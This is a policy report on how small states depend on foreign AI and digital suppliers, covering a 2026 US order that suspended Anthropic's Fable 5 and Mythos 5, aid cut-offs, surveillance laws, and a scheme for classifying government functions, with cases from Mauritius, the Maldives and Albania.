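| Cut-off | Stops the service, or stops paying for it | The loss, at once |
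| Observation | Reads or copies what the ministry sends and stores | Usually nothing |
| Steering | Sets defaults, refusals, language coverage and updates | A gradual change in the answers, if somebody is testing them |
| Conditions | Ties continued supply to other concessions | A demand, often an informal one |

The evidence is much better for some of these forms of control than for others. Governments have openly cut off services. They also have legal powers to read foreign data, though there is no known case of those powers being used against a small state's government. Some of the best-known stories are accusations that the accused deny.

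### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards, including classifiers, small automated filters that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of these filters, and their report reached the American government.

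The administration tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back and failed, an official told Axios for its *Scoop*. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the law firm HSF Kramer reports that the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

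Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The partners were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

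The stated reason was national security. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic argued that the danger was slight. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including a Chinese one, found the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the American government's testing centre agreed that the safeguards, old and new, were extremely strong. *The New York Times* reported that some officials later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading. A foreign ministry that had lost the service on 12 June could not judge these claims, because the government had not published its evidence or described it in the letter.

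### Legal basis, notice and remedy

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to nearly every foreigner. It also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

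It is doubtful that these rules cover a chatbot. An export normally means sending an item abroad or, under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. A Fable user types a question and receives text, but never sees the model's code or trained parameters. The bureau had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the deemed-export rule already exempts compiled software, even though an engineer can reverse-engineer it with enough effort.

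Commerce published no criteria for its decision, and the letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained it on 16 June. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy, because their continuity plans and contracts covered a supplier's failure, whereas Anthropic was obeying an order. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court could decide whether the order was lawful. Farrell and Newman's 2019 judgment that the United States could not cut others off from online services may still be right as a matter of law, but in practice Commerce did so with one letter.

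### What allies asked for and what they got

At the G7 summit that week, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that his country would not buy them "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Washington did so even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The European Union opened talks with the White House about access, as The Next Web reported in *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency also lacked access to the models.

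Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, drew the same lesson, telling colleagues that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can end overnight (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (The Straits Times, 2026), the researcher Roy Ka-Wei Lee asked readers to imagine a bank's AI assistant stopping halfway through checking a suspicious payment. If Britain and the European Union could get nothing faster than everyone else, a state of 100,000 people should not plan on a special arrangement.

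### The limits of the June case

Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, including Opus 4.8, its most capable earlier model. Fable had been public for three days, so hardly any government service can have depended on it. The exceptions would have been systems that switch automatically to a supplier's newest model, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig singled out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A ministry can avoid this risk by setting its systems to use a specific model it has tested.

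Washington did not aim the order at small states either, and probably not at allies at all. *The Anthropic episode*, by the Grenoble law professor Christakis, makes the fullest argument for this. Christakis had criticised the order for restricting users by nationality when the stated concern was dangerous use. He points out that, according to press reports, the government first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have covered Americans too, and that it seemed satisfied when everyone lost access. No American agency has a clear power to recall an AI model from the domestic market. Export control was the strongest tool available, and it applies only to foreigners.

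His reading makes little difference to a ministry whose service has stopped, but it helps to predict which services are at risk. A government acting from fear of hacking will restrict the newest and most capable models first. A tax office that runs its chat service on a two-year-old model therefore faces a much smaller risk of this kind than a cybersecurity team that wants the best model available. A government can also limit access without cutting off an existing service. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the American government asked it to, without any order. Foreign customers lost no existing service because they had never had access to the model.

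Other suppliers have cut off particular customers, on other legal grounds. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi and regained the services within days. In May 2025 the Associated Press had reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court itself. *Dependence Day?* (2026), from the French AI and Digital Council, calls the June order a further step towards the "normalisation" of such cut-offs, which may overstate the trend, given how few cases there are. Nayara's experience suggests that a customer fares better when the supplier has a local business and is subject to local courts, which few small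 states can count on.

### When a funder withdraws

A funder can end a service by withdrawing its money, without needing a legal argument. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in American foreign aid, and within days officials began telling contractors around the world to stop work. In March the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency.

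Several data systems that other governments relied on stopped operating when they lost their funding. The Demographic and Health Surveys had measured births, child deaths and disease in about 90 countries since the 1980s. The contractor running them posted a notice that the programme was "currently on pause". In late January, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which forecasts food shortages, took its website offline. The managers of DATIM, the database in which PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, collected results from clinics, took it offline too. The famine network resumed publishing later in the year, and the Gates Foundation paid to finish Demographic and Health Surveys already under way.

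DATIM used DHIS2, an open-source health information system that the University of Oslo maintains and dozens of health ministries run for their own reporting. When the American copy went offline, the ministries' copies kept working. But UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for HIV, found that countries were losing data staff whose salaries the United States had paid, and these systems are of little use without staff to enter the data.

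Lesotho is the clearest example among small states. It has about 2.3 million people, the World Bank counts it as a small state, and nearly one adult in five has HIV. Its foreign minister, Lejone Mpotjoana, acknowledged in March 2025 that the health sector had relied on American money and was feeling the loss. The effect on statistics will take longer to appear, because Lesotho finished its latest health survey in early 2024 and the pause will matter only when officials need the next one. Much less public information exists on the Caribbean and the Pacific, where American health programmes were smaller and fewer reporters were looking, so nobody can say with confidence how many local databases or dashboards lapsed there.

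A ministry that uses a donor platform often has no contract for the service, because the contract is between the donor and the firm that runs it. The ministry may learn from the firm's local staff that the service is ending. The amount of warning also varies. In February 2025 Britain said it would cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, which gave recipients time to plan. Contractors for the United States had only days' notice. The Caribbean's CARTAC, which has many contributors, was better protected than schemes that depended on USAID alone.

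### Steering through defaults and updates

Fable 5 returned in July with stricter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless programming requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A small ministry's only programmer, trying to repair a security hole in the tax website, might therefore get help from a weaker model as a side effect of a settlement between an American company and its government.

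Most steering happens when suppliers change their models to make them safer, cheaper or more pleasant, and each change reaches every customer. Sometimes the change is a mistake or an abuse. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. The company blamed an unauthorised edit to the chatbot's standing instructions. Seven months later xAI announced its programme with El Salvador's public schools. A school system can test a chatbot before adopting it, but it will learn little from that test about the effects of later edits.

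A model's default answers can also reflect a government's views. The chat service of the Chinese company DeepSeek will not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan. This would be awkward for Palau or Tuvalu, which have long recognised Taiwan, if their civil servants or pupils used it every day. American models are also slanted in what they refuse and what they assume about law and family life, but no law requires their makers to follow an official line in answers to foreigners.

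A supplier can also influence a country less visibly, through the languages its AI handles well. Companies focus on widely used languages, and Tuvaluan has perhaps 11,000 speakers. If a government assistant answers well in English and badly in Tuvaluan, citizens will tend to switch to English, a change in language policy that the government never decided to make. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest adapting an open-weight model to a neglected language and put the cost at single-digit millions of dollars, which is still a lot for a small island government.

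Stanford researchers who examined "sovereign AI" offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI found that moving the equipment onto national soil does not remove this kind of control, according to *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026). There is no public case of a government using the defaults of an AI service to influence a particular small state, but such a case would be hard to recognise unless the state had asked the service the same test questions after each update.

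### Conditions on continued supply

The United States has tried to ration AI by country. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a framework that gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips, shut out countries under arms embargoes, and capped supplies to everyone else. The preferred group included small countries such as Norway, Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, but not Estonia or Iceland, although both are members of NATO. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations, including the caps, took effect.

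Deals with individual states have lasted better. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a very large data-centre campus. The Emirates had money, electricity and a location that Washington wanted. A poorer state would face similar terms and have less to offer.

The newest conditions concern chips. Since 19 November 2026, sending advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil has required an American licence, because the US Commerce Department fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for qualifying buyers whose parent company has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company in Singapore may be able to import chips without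 a licence when a Singaporean one cannot. The rule makes it harder for Singapore to hedge between American and Chinese firms. A government that plans to run an open-weight model on its own machines should check whether it could still buy replacement machines.

Conditions imposed on a supplier can also affect its customers. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, to get the June controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change. Foreign governments that use Claude now depend on a company's promises to a government they did not elect and cannot petition. Donors set conditions more openly, as the World Bank did for St Lucia's loan.

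### Legal powers to observe

The main American law is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It grew out of a drug investigation in which Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps them. To read the content of messages, an investigator needs a warrant from an American judge, who must find probable cause of a crime. The provider can ask the court to cancel the demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has signed a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first two countries to bring such agreements into force. A small state without one would have to rely on the older and vaguer principle that courts should respect foreign law.

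A data centre on national soil does not stop a supplier's government from demanding data that the supplier controls. Encryption helps protect stored files if the state alone holds the keys, since the supplier can then hand over only scrambled text. It helps much less with AI, because a model has to work on readable text. A supplier that runs the model can therefore normally read users' questions, unless it uses special hardware that hides the work from its own staff. The longer a supplier keeps conversations, the more a government can demand. Anthropic required customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. After the June order, it changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality.

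American prosecutors are not publicly known to have used the Act to obtain a small state's government records. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French public data to American authorities without France's consent, but that it had never happened. Chatham House, the London research institute, reports that worry about the Act is growing even among American allies, and cites a Canadian government paper from November 2025.

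Intelligence agencies work under other laws, and in their case there is evidence of powers being used against a small state. In 2014 *The Intercept*, drawing on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency, reported that the agency was recording virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas, a country of about 400,000 people. According to the documents, it got in through access that the Bahamas had lawfully granted to American drug investigators. The Bahamian government asked Washington for an explanation. The case is old and concerns telephones, but it is the closest precedent for a foreign-run AI platform, because the state let an outsider into its network for one purpose and the outsider used that access for another.

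China's laws give the state broader powers with fewer outside checks. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or security agencies need data, and forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. The Chinese government and Huawei, the telecommunications company, say that nothing in these laws compels a company to install secret access in equipment abroad. That may be a fair reading, but China has no independent courts to enforce it against the security services. The laws apply most directly to data that reach China, such as data entered into DeepSeek's own app. They matter far less to a ministry that downloads the model and runs it on its own computers.

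### Two disputed cases

In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had been leaking data to China for five years. China had paid about $200 million for the building, which opened in 2012, and Chinese firms had equipped it. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that technicians had noticed heavy network traffic between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty, and had traced it to servers in Shanghai. They also said a search had found hidden microphones. The *Financial Times* found sources who confirmed the data transfers.

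China's ambassador to the African Union called the story absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the Union's commission, called the allegations totally false. Huawei, which had supplied much of the computer equipment, denied any part in a leak.

Every party had an interest. France competes with China for influence in Africa, though *Le Monde* is independent of the French government. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which publicised Huawei's role that July, receives money from Australia's defence department, and Australia banned Huawei from its 5G networks a month later. Faki issued his denial on a visit to Beijing, and the Chinese government had given the Union its headquarters. The story is more likely true than not, because the accounts are detailed and come from several insiders, and the Union replaced its servers, according to *Le Monde*. It remains an allegation because nobody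 has published the traffic logs or a technical report that outsiders could check. In 2020 Reuters reported on an internal memo about a separate incident, which China also denied. Japanese researchers had warned the Union that suspected Chinese hackers were taking footage from its security cameras.

The second case is weaker. Huawei built Papua New Guinea's national data centre, which opened in 2018, with a Chinese state loan of about $53 million. Two years later the *Australian Financial Review* obtained a report that the Australian government had paid for on behalf of Papua New Guinea's cybersecurity centre. The consultants found outdated encryption, core equipment that bypassed the firewalls, and firewalls that their maker had stopped supporting before the centre opened. They judged that outsiders could easily intercept the data. Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and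 the customer's requirements.

The newspaper's headline accused Huawei of building the centre to spy. The findings support only the narrower claim that poor security left the centre open to Chinese agencies and everyone else, and the consultants did not show that anyone had taken data. Australia had its own stake, since it had financed an undersea cable to Papua New Guinea to keep Huawei from building it. The consultants also reported expired licences and failing batteries, which they attributed to a lack of operating funds. The centre was barely usable, which hurt the government every day, and an official who worried only about spying would have missed this.

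### Whether lost customers restrain suppliers

Suppliers and their governments have reason to be careful with these powers, because customers who feel threatened go elsewhere. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control may increase American leverage for a while but later push allies to reduce their dependence. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects countries that fear a cut-off to turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA, another Washington policy institute, says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski add that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

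GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is a good precedent. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and Russia and China built or revived theirs. But replacing a foreign system is slow even for a rich continent, and Galileo began its first services only in December 2016. The European Commission's June 2026 plan for technological independence would apply its strong sovereignty standard to only about a tenth of cloud contracts.

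The restraint is weaker still when the customer is tiny. DW put Anthropic's yearly revenue at nearly $47 billion in June 2026. A small state's $5 million contract would be about 0.01% of that, so losing it would cost the company almost nothing. The reaction of larger customers deters a supplier, and they react when they can see the cut-off and fear being next. Lithuania, with fewer than three million people, experienced this in 2021, when Chinese customs stopped clearing its goods after it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius. Losing Lithuania's market meant little to China, but the European Union took the matter to the World Trade Organization on Lithuania's behalf.

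One argument for a small state buying the same product on the same terms as bigger countries is that the supplier could then hardly cut it off without alarming those countries. That would not have helped on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic's largest customers also lost access to Fable.

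## Deciding which government functions may run on a foreign platform

The harm a supplier can do by cutting off a service or reading its data depends on what the government uses the service for. A ministry that lost its translation tool for 19 days, as users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to that model in June 2026, would publish some notices late. A border post that lost its identity-checking system would have to close or let people through unchecked. A small state cannot protect every function equally, because the same few officials would have to do all the work. Two of them can use a spreadsheet to sort the functions by risk before any supplier makes an offer.

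### What to record about each function

The list should contain functions, not products. An assistant that drafts road closure notices and summarises asylum files is one product with two functions, which may need different treatment.

For each function, officials record which company or other body controls each layer, from the chips to the staff, and which country's law binds it. Nearly every function will have a foreign entry, but the record still helps officials see which suppliers recur. According to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 65% of the world's cloud market in 2024, so a government that buys five applications from five firms may find all of them running in one company's data centres.

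Officials also estimate how long the state could manage without the service, using only the fallback that exists today. If nobody has printed the paper forms for years and the clerks who processed them have retired, the state may manage for only hours, even if the continuity plan assumes longer.

Removing names protects people less in a small population, so it is easy to underestimate what an outsider could learn. A country of 100,000 has roughly 1,400 residents aged 14. About 700 are girls, and perhaps 70 of them live in a district with a tenth of the population. One more detail, such as a parent's job or an unusual illness, may be enough to identify a particular girl. In a country of 10 million, a district with the same share of the population would have about 7,000 girls of that age.

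Finally, officials record whether the system advises or decides. A human signature on each decision is weak evidence that the system only advises, because an officer who approves 300 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each and will usually accept them. If staff almost never overrule the system, it is making the decisions, even if it is usually right.

### The three classes

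| Class | Which functions belong in it | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Open to any supplier | The supplier sees only public or soon-to-be-public material, the state could manage for a month without the service, and a person checks the output | Buy on price and quality |
| Allowed with safeguards | The function fails at least one of those conditions but meets none of those for national control | Use a foreign supplier, with limits on data, a working fallback and regular tests |
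| Kept under national control | An outsider could track most residents or copy data that nobody can replace; or a day's loss would stop revenue, borders or emergency help; or the system decides on liberty or basic rights | Buy software and help abroad, but hold the data and the keys, and be able to change or stop the system without the supplier's consent |

A serious answer to any one question is enough to put a function in the strictest class. Heeks's scheme for judging government computer projects adds up the gaps between design and reality, which works for estimating the overall odds of failure. Adding up the answers would be misleading here. A fingerprint database might do well on every other question and still cause permanent harm if somebody copied it, because people's fingerprints can't be replaced.

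The classes determine only where a function may run. The government still has to decide whether to perform the function at all, and in some cases it should buy nothing.

### Five functions in an invented state

Suppose a state of 100,000 people is considering AI for five functions. Two officials might fill in the record like this.

| Function | Foreign layers | Time without it | What an outsider could learn | Advises or decides | Class |
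|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating public notices | All except staff | A month or more | Text that will soon be public | Advises; a translator checks | Open |
| School tutoring | All except teachers | A school term | Children's progress, worries and family details | Advises pupils | Safeguards |
| Customs risk scoring | Chips, model, application | Two weeks | Each firm's trade, and which cargo escapes inspection | Advises, but nobody opens low-scoring cargo | Safeguards |
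| Digital identity | Chips, some software | Hours | Which services each resident uses, and when | Decides who gets in | National control |
| Police video analysis | Chips, cameras, software | Months | Where residents go, and with whom | Advises, but can lead to arrest | National control |

Two assessors may disagree about translation because one is thinking of planning notices and the other of cyclone warnings. A warning cannot wait a month, and a wrong word in it could kill somebody. These are two functions, and the solution is to give each its own row. Routine notices stay open to any supplier, while a translator prepares the emergency warnings in advance and keeps them on paper.

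Tutoring fits better in a class that requires safeguards than in the open class. Children tell a patient chatbot things they would not tell a teacher, and numbered accounts do little to hide who they are in a country with 1,400 children of each age. An assessor might still argue for the open class, because pupils can use numbered accounts and schools can go back to textbooks. The safeguards could include a short limit on how long the supplier keeps conversations and a ban on training its models on them.

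A finance official may see customs scoring as a tool that helps officers choose which cargo to open, and they could go back to choosing by hand if it stopped. A police officer may worry that anyone able to alter the scores could help a drug shipment avoid inspection. Random checks guard against this. Suppose 2,000 consignments arrive each month and officers open the 200 with the highest scores, plus 40 chosen at random from the rest. If they find violations in 30 of the 200 (15%) and 5 of the 40 (12.5%), the scoring is barely better than chance, and officials should find out why. If they find only one in the 40 (2.5%), the scoring is working. Forty is a small sample, so officers should pool several months of results before drawing a conclusion. They don't need access to the model's inner workings to do this.

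If the lottery revealed serious smuggling that the scores had missed, or if customs could not spare the officers to run it, the police officer would be right and scoring should move to national control. The software that records declarations and collects duty is a separate function, and any state that depends on trade taxes should already have it under national control.

### Digital identity and the Maldives' eFaas

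The Maldives has about half a million people and more than a thousand islands. Its residents sign in to government services with eFaas, a digital identity run by the state's National Centre for Information Technology. State ownership makes eFaas a national platform rather than a foreign one. The government cannot keep a service counter on every island, so many people have no quick alternative when a login fails.

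Much less is public about eFaas than about some foreign-supplied systems, including which of its parts depend on suppliers abroad. The best evidence on the choices its managers face comes from Mohamed Shareef, formerly the Centre's chief information officer and later minister of state for technology. His *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* discusses small states in general and does not name eFaas. He estimates that a small state buying a national identity system may have two credible vendors to choose from, and that its contract is trivial to either. The data may already be in a foreign cloud, and moving them would break a service that people depend on. He also describes governments quietly ignoring their own laws on keeping data in the country to keep services running.

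Shareef argues that a small state cannot fully secure three things at once: citizens' ability to contest automated decisions, the state's independence from foreign vendors, and the technical ability to audit and modify the system. He gives the example of a hypothetical order that no vendor could fill, for a biometric identity system that every citizen can use, that creates no means of surveillance, that the state can audit completely, and that costs less than half a million dollars.

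He now advises on digital transformation at a consultancy, and the claim that governments face an impossible choice is good for that business. But the constraints he describes are plausible, and they explain why assessors would disagree over identity systems. One assessor would say that a large foreign company guards a database better than an office of twenty people, while another would find a leak or a cut-off intolerable, however rare. They can often settle this by dividing the system, so that the state keeps the register of people, the encryption keys and the record of who logged in where. A foreign company may then supply the software and maintain it under supervision, on test data wherever possible. An official reviewing a system like eFaas should therefore ask where the register and its backups are stored, and whether any step, such as comparing a face with a photograph, sends data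 abroad.

### Police video and the Mauritius cameras

Mauritius, with about 1.26 million people, bought the most sensitive of these functions without first classifying it. According to *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?* (Kasenally, 2022), Huawei made the government an unsolicited bid in early 2015 for a "Safe City" camera network. Officials waived competitive tendering and chose Mauritius Telecom to operate it, and the Export-Import Bank of China lent the money. By 2022, the network had 2,760 of its planned 4,000 cameras fully operational, and they could recognise faces and number plates. Kasenally, who teaches at the University of Mauritius, wrote for the National Endowment for Democracy, which is funded by the American Congress and has long criticised Chinese surveillance exports. However, government auditors had raised similar concerns about secrecy.

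L'Express' *Rapport de l’Audit- Safe City* (2021) sets out those auditors' findings. The police had signed contracts worth $465.3 million over 20 years, or about $370 for each resident. (Totals of about $456 million given elsewhere seem to leave out the camera poles.) The yearly fee on the main contract rises from $16.6 million to $21.6 million after seven years. The constitution entitles the auditors to see all government accounts, but confidentiality clauses kept them from seeing the contracts. Eighteen months after the planned completion date, acceptance tests had covered 756 of 2,000 camera sites, one of seven local command centres was in service, and there was no final agreement on service levels for the servers. Police staff supervised the project without an outside consultant.

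The results are mixed. Members of parliament told Kasenally that when they asked for footage of crimes in their constituencies, the police said that the cameras were not working or that they could not access the images. By August 2026, investigators were using footage in a cannabis-trafficking inquiry that reached the husband of a junior minister, Le Mauricien's *AXE La-Réunion/Maurice* reports, so the cameras can help with a case, even one that embarrasses the government. But the Institute of Development Studies, a British research body, examined such systems in 11 African countries, including Mauritius, and found no compelling evidence that they reduce crime, according to the law firm CMS. That does not prove that the cameras fail, but a government spending $370 a head should have asked for some evidence that they work.

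Assessors could disagree about whether all video analysis belongs under national control. Counting cars at a junction seems harmless enough to allow with safeguards, but matching faces does not, and both can run on the same cameras. In July 2026 the Mauritian government said it would use the Safe City network to catch drivers who speed or use their phones, with other offences likely to follow, according to Le Mauricien's *Sur les routes*. It was also considering AI to detect offences automatically. In Le Defi Media Group's *Safe City et intelligence artificielle*, the lawyer Assadullah Durbarry argues that the Data Protection Act of 2017 is no longer fully suited to such systems and that a person must take the final decision. A state that wants only traffic counts should buy equipment that cannot identify faces, because a later government could break a promise not to use the feature.

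It is also proving hard to find competing suppliers for the network. In August 2026 the politician Dev Sunassy complained to the Financial Crimes Commission about the renewal of the contract for its central software and servers. He says the two bids differed by about 700 million rupees and the authorities chose the more expensive one, Le Mauricien's *FCC* reports. His allegation rests on a whistleblower, and a more expensive bid can be the better one.

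### When national control protects nobody

Mauritius also shows the limits of the strictest class. Its data protection law has a good reputation, but a clause lets the prime minister override it for national security, defence or public security. In October 2024 somebody leaked recordings of phone calls between politicians, journalists and diplomats. The following February a new prime minister, Navinchandra Ramgoolam, told parliament that he had halted a mass surveillance system allegedly set up by the previous government, according to International IDEA's *Mauritius* (2025). He based this accusation against his political rivals on preliminary findings by the police and foreign experts. If he was right, the danger to Mauritians came from their own government, and rules about foreign suppliers would not have protected them.

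A government's own decision can also let in foreign influence. Kasenally recounts that India, with the Mauritian government's permission, intercepted traffic on an undersea internet cable because it feared Chinese spying through Huawei equipment.

A court did protect Mauritians in an earlier case. In 2013 the government introduced an identity card with fingerprints, in a partnership with Singapore that the scholar Chiumbu describes. People objected, the courts ruled on the card in 2015, and the government erased a database holding the fingerprints of more than 900,000 people, according to L'Express. It kept taking fingerprints, but only to produce the cards. Erasing the database cost 23 million rupees, on top of the 1.1 billion already spent on the cards.

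Before placing a function under national control, officials should ask who could stop the ministry from abusing it, and how quickly. If no court, auditor or regulator could, moving the system home changes who can misuse it and may make misuse easier. A foreign operator may be safer for an email service in a country with a vindictive government, because it has less interest in local politics. This does not apply to surveillance equipment, whose supplier wants to please the government buying it. It is better to collect less data, for example by leaving fingerprints out of a register so that they cannot leak from it, whether it is run at home or abroad.

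A national system can also be weak. In 2022, attackers whom Albania and the United States linked to Iran knocked out Albania's online government services, and the state agency that ran them needed foreign help to recover.

### Diella and the pilot that grows

The same Albanian agency, known as AKSHI, launched a chatbot called Diella in January 2025 to help people use the government's online portal. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that AKSHI built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella a "minister" to oversee public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Albania has about 2.4 million people, above the World Bank's threshold for a small state,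 but few countries of any size have given an AI system such a prominent public role.

Diella's work was much narrower than its title. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions on its own. According to DESIblitz, it was meant to help at four stages of a tender (drafting the terms, setting the criteria for bidders, setting the price ceiling and checking documents), with a human expert approving each stage.

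In 2026 Rama presented an expanded plan for a procurement system, not yet built, in which Diella would compile a file on any company from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The economy minister has set a target of autumn 2027 for bringing AI into procurement, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

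A chatbot that tells people which form to fill in might belong in the open class if it asks for no personal details, but the procurement system clearly does not. An outsider who could read it would see price ceilings before the bids came in, and a dishonest company would pay for that information. Losing the service could delay every tender. Whoever writes the criteria for bidders also strongly influences who wins, even if an official approves the final decision. The procurement system needs at least strong safeguards, and a strict assessor would keep it under national control.

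National control would mean control by AKSHI, the agency behind Albania's AI minister, Diella. This is awkward because prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director and deputy director over tenders allegedly rigged for a criminal group. No one has been indicted, and Diella's development was not among those tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The charges still matter for the design because an AI system cannot protect tenders from the people who control its instructions and data, so an office outside AKSHI should hold the logs.

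There are no results yet by which to judge Diella. According to Rama's figures, contracts awarded without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before Diella had any real part in procurement. A fair evaluation would therefore use 2.4% as its baseline.

In the invented state, the harmless translation tool could grow in the same way. A ministry wants to write to residents in the language they prefer, so an engineer connects the tool to the population register. A service in the open class now has the names, addresses and languages of 100,000 people. Nobody has made a new decision, because officials had already approved the product and the engineer saw the connection as a routine technical change.

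A government can prevent this by approving each function together with the data it uses, so that adding a register, finding a new use or moving from giving advice to making decisions reopens the approval. The office that owns a register should also issue its access keys, so that the engineer has to ask someone with no stake in the pilot's success.

### What a very small regulator can inspect

All of this depends on somebody checking, but Shareef writes that a data protection authority in a small island state may have one to five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. *Strengthening the artificial intelligence readiness of the Caribbean* (2025), from the UN regional economic commission ECLAC, found that no Caribbean state had adopted an AI law and only one had a national AI strategy. It suggested training regulators and legislators before writing AI-specific laws, and working on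 data protection and automated decisions in the meantime.

Suppose the regulator in the invented state has one technical officer, who works 200 days a year. A full review of a system takes 25 days, and retesting it after an update takes four. If each of the five systems changes six times a year, the reviews take 125 days and the retests 120. The total of 245 days is 45 more than she has, even without counting complaints. If she uses the classification to limit full reviews and retests to customs, identity and police video, the total falls to 147 days, leaving 53 for tutoring, complaints and everything else.

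A three-person office would have trouble getting information as well as finding time. The Mauritian auditors could not read the contracts even though they had a constitutional right to the accounts, and the office would have less influence than they did. A supplier that earns almost nothing from the country has little reason to answer technical questions. The officer may also need help understanding the system from the ministry that chose it.

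She can still test a system without access to the model. She can run a fixed set of cases after each update and compare the answers, or ask for a random sample of decisions and have a specialist redo them by hand. Shareef proposes standards that would support this, including logs that reveal tampering, advance notice of changes to a model, and a human reviewer with real power to overturn a decision. He says two of his five requirements can already be met with open-source code, which even an office of three could use. He does not expect any island of a few hundred thousand people to audit an advanced model alone, and recommends that neighbours share specialists.

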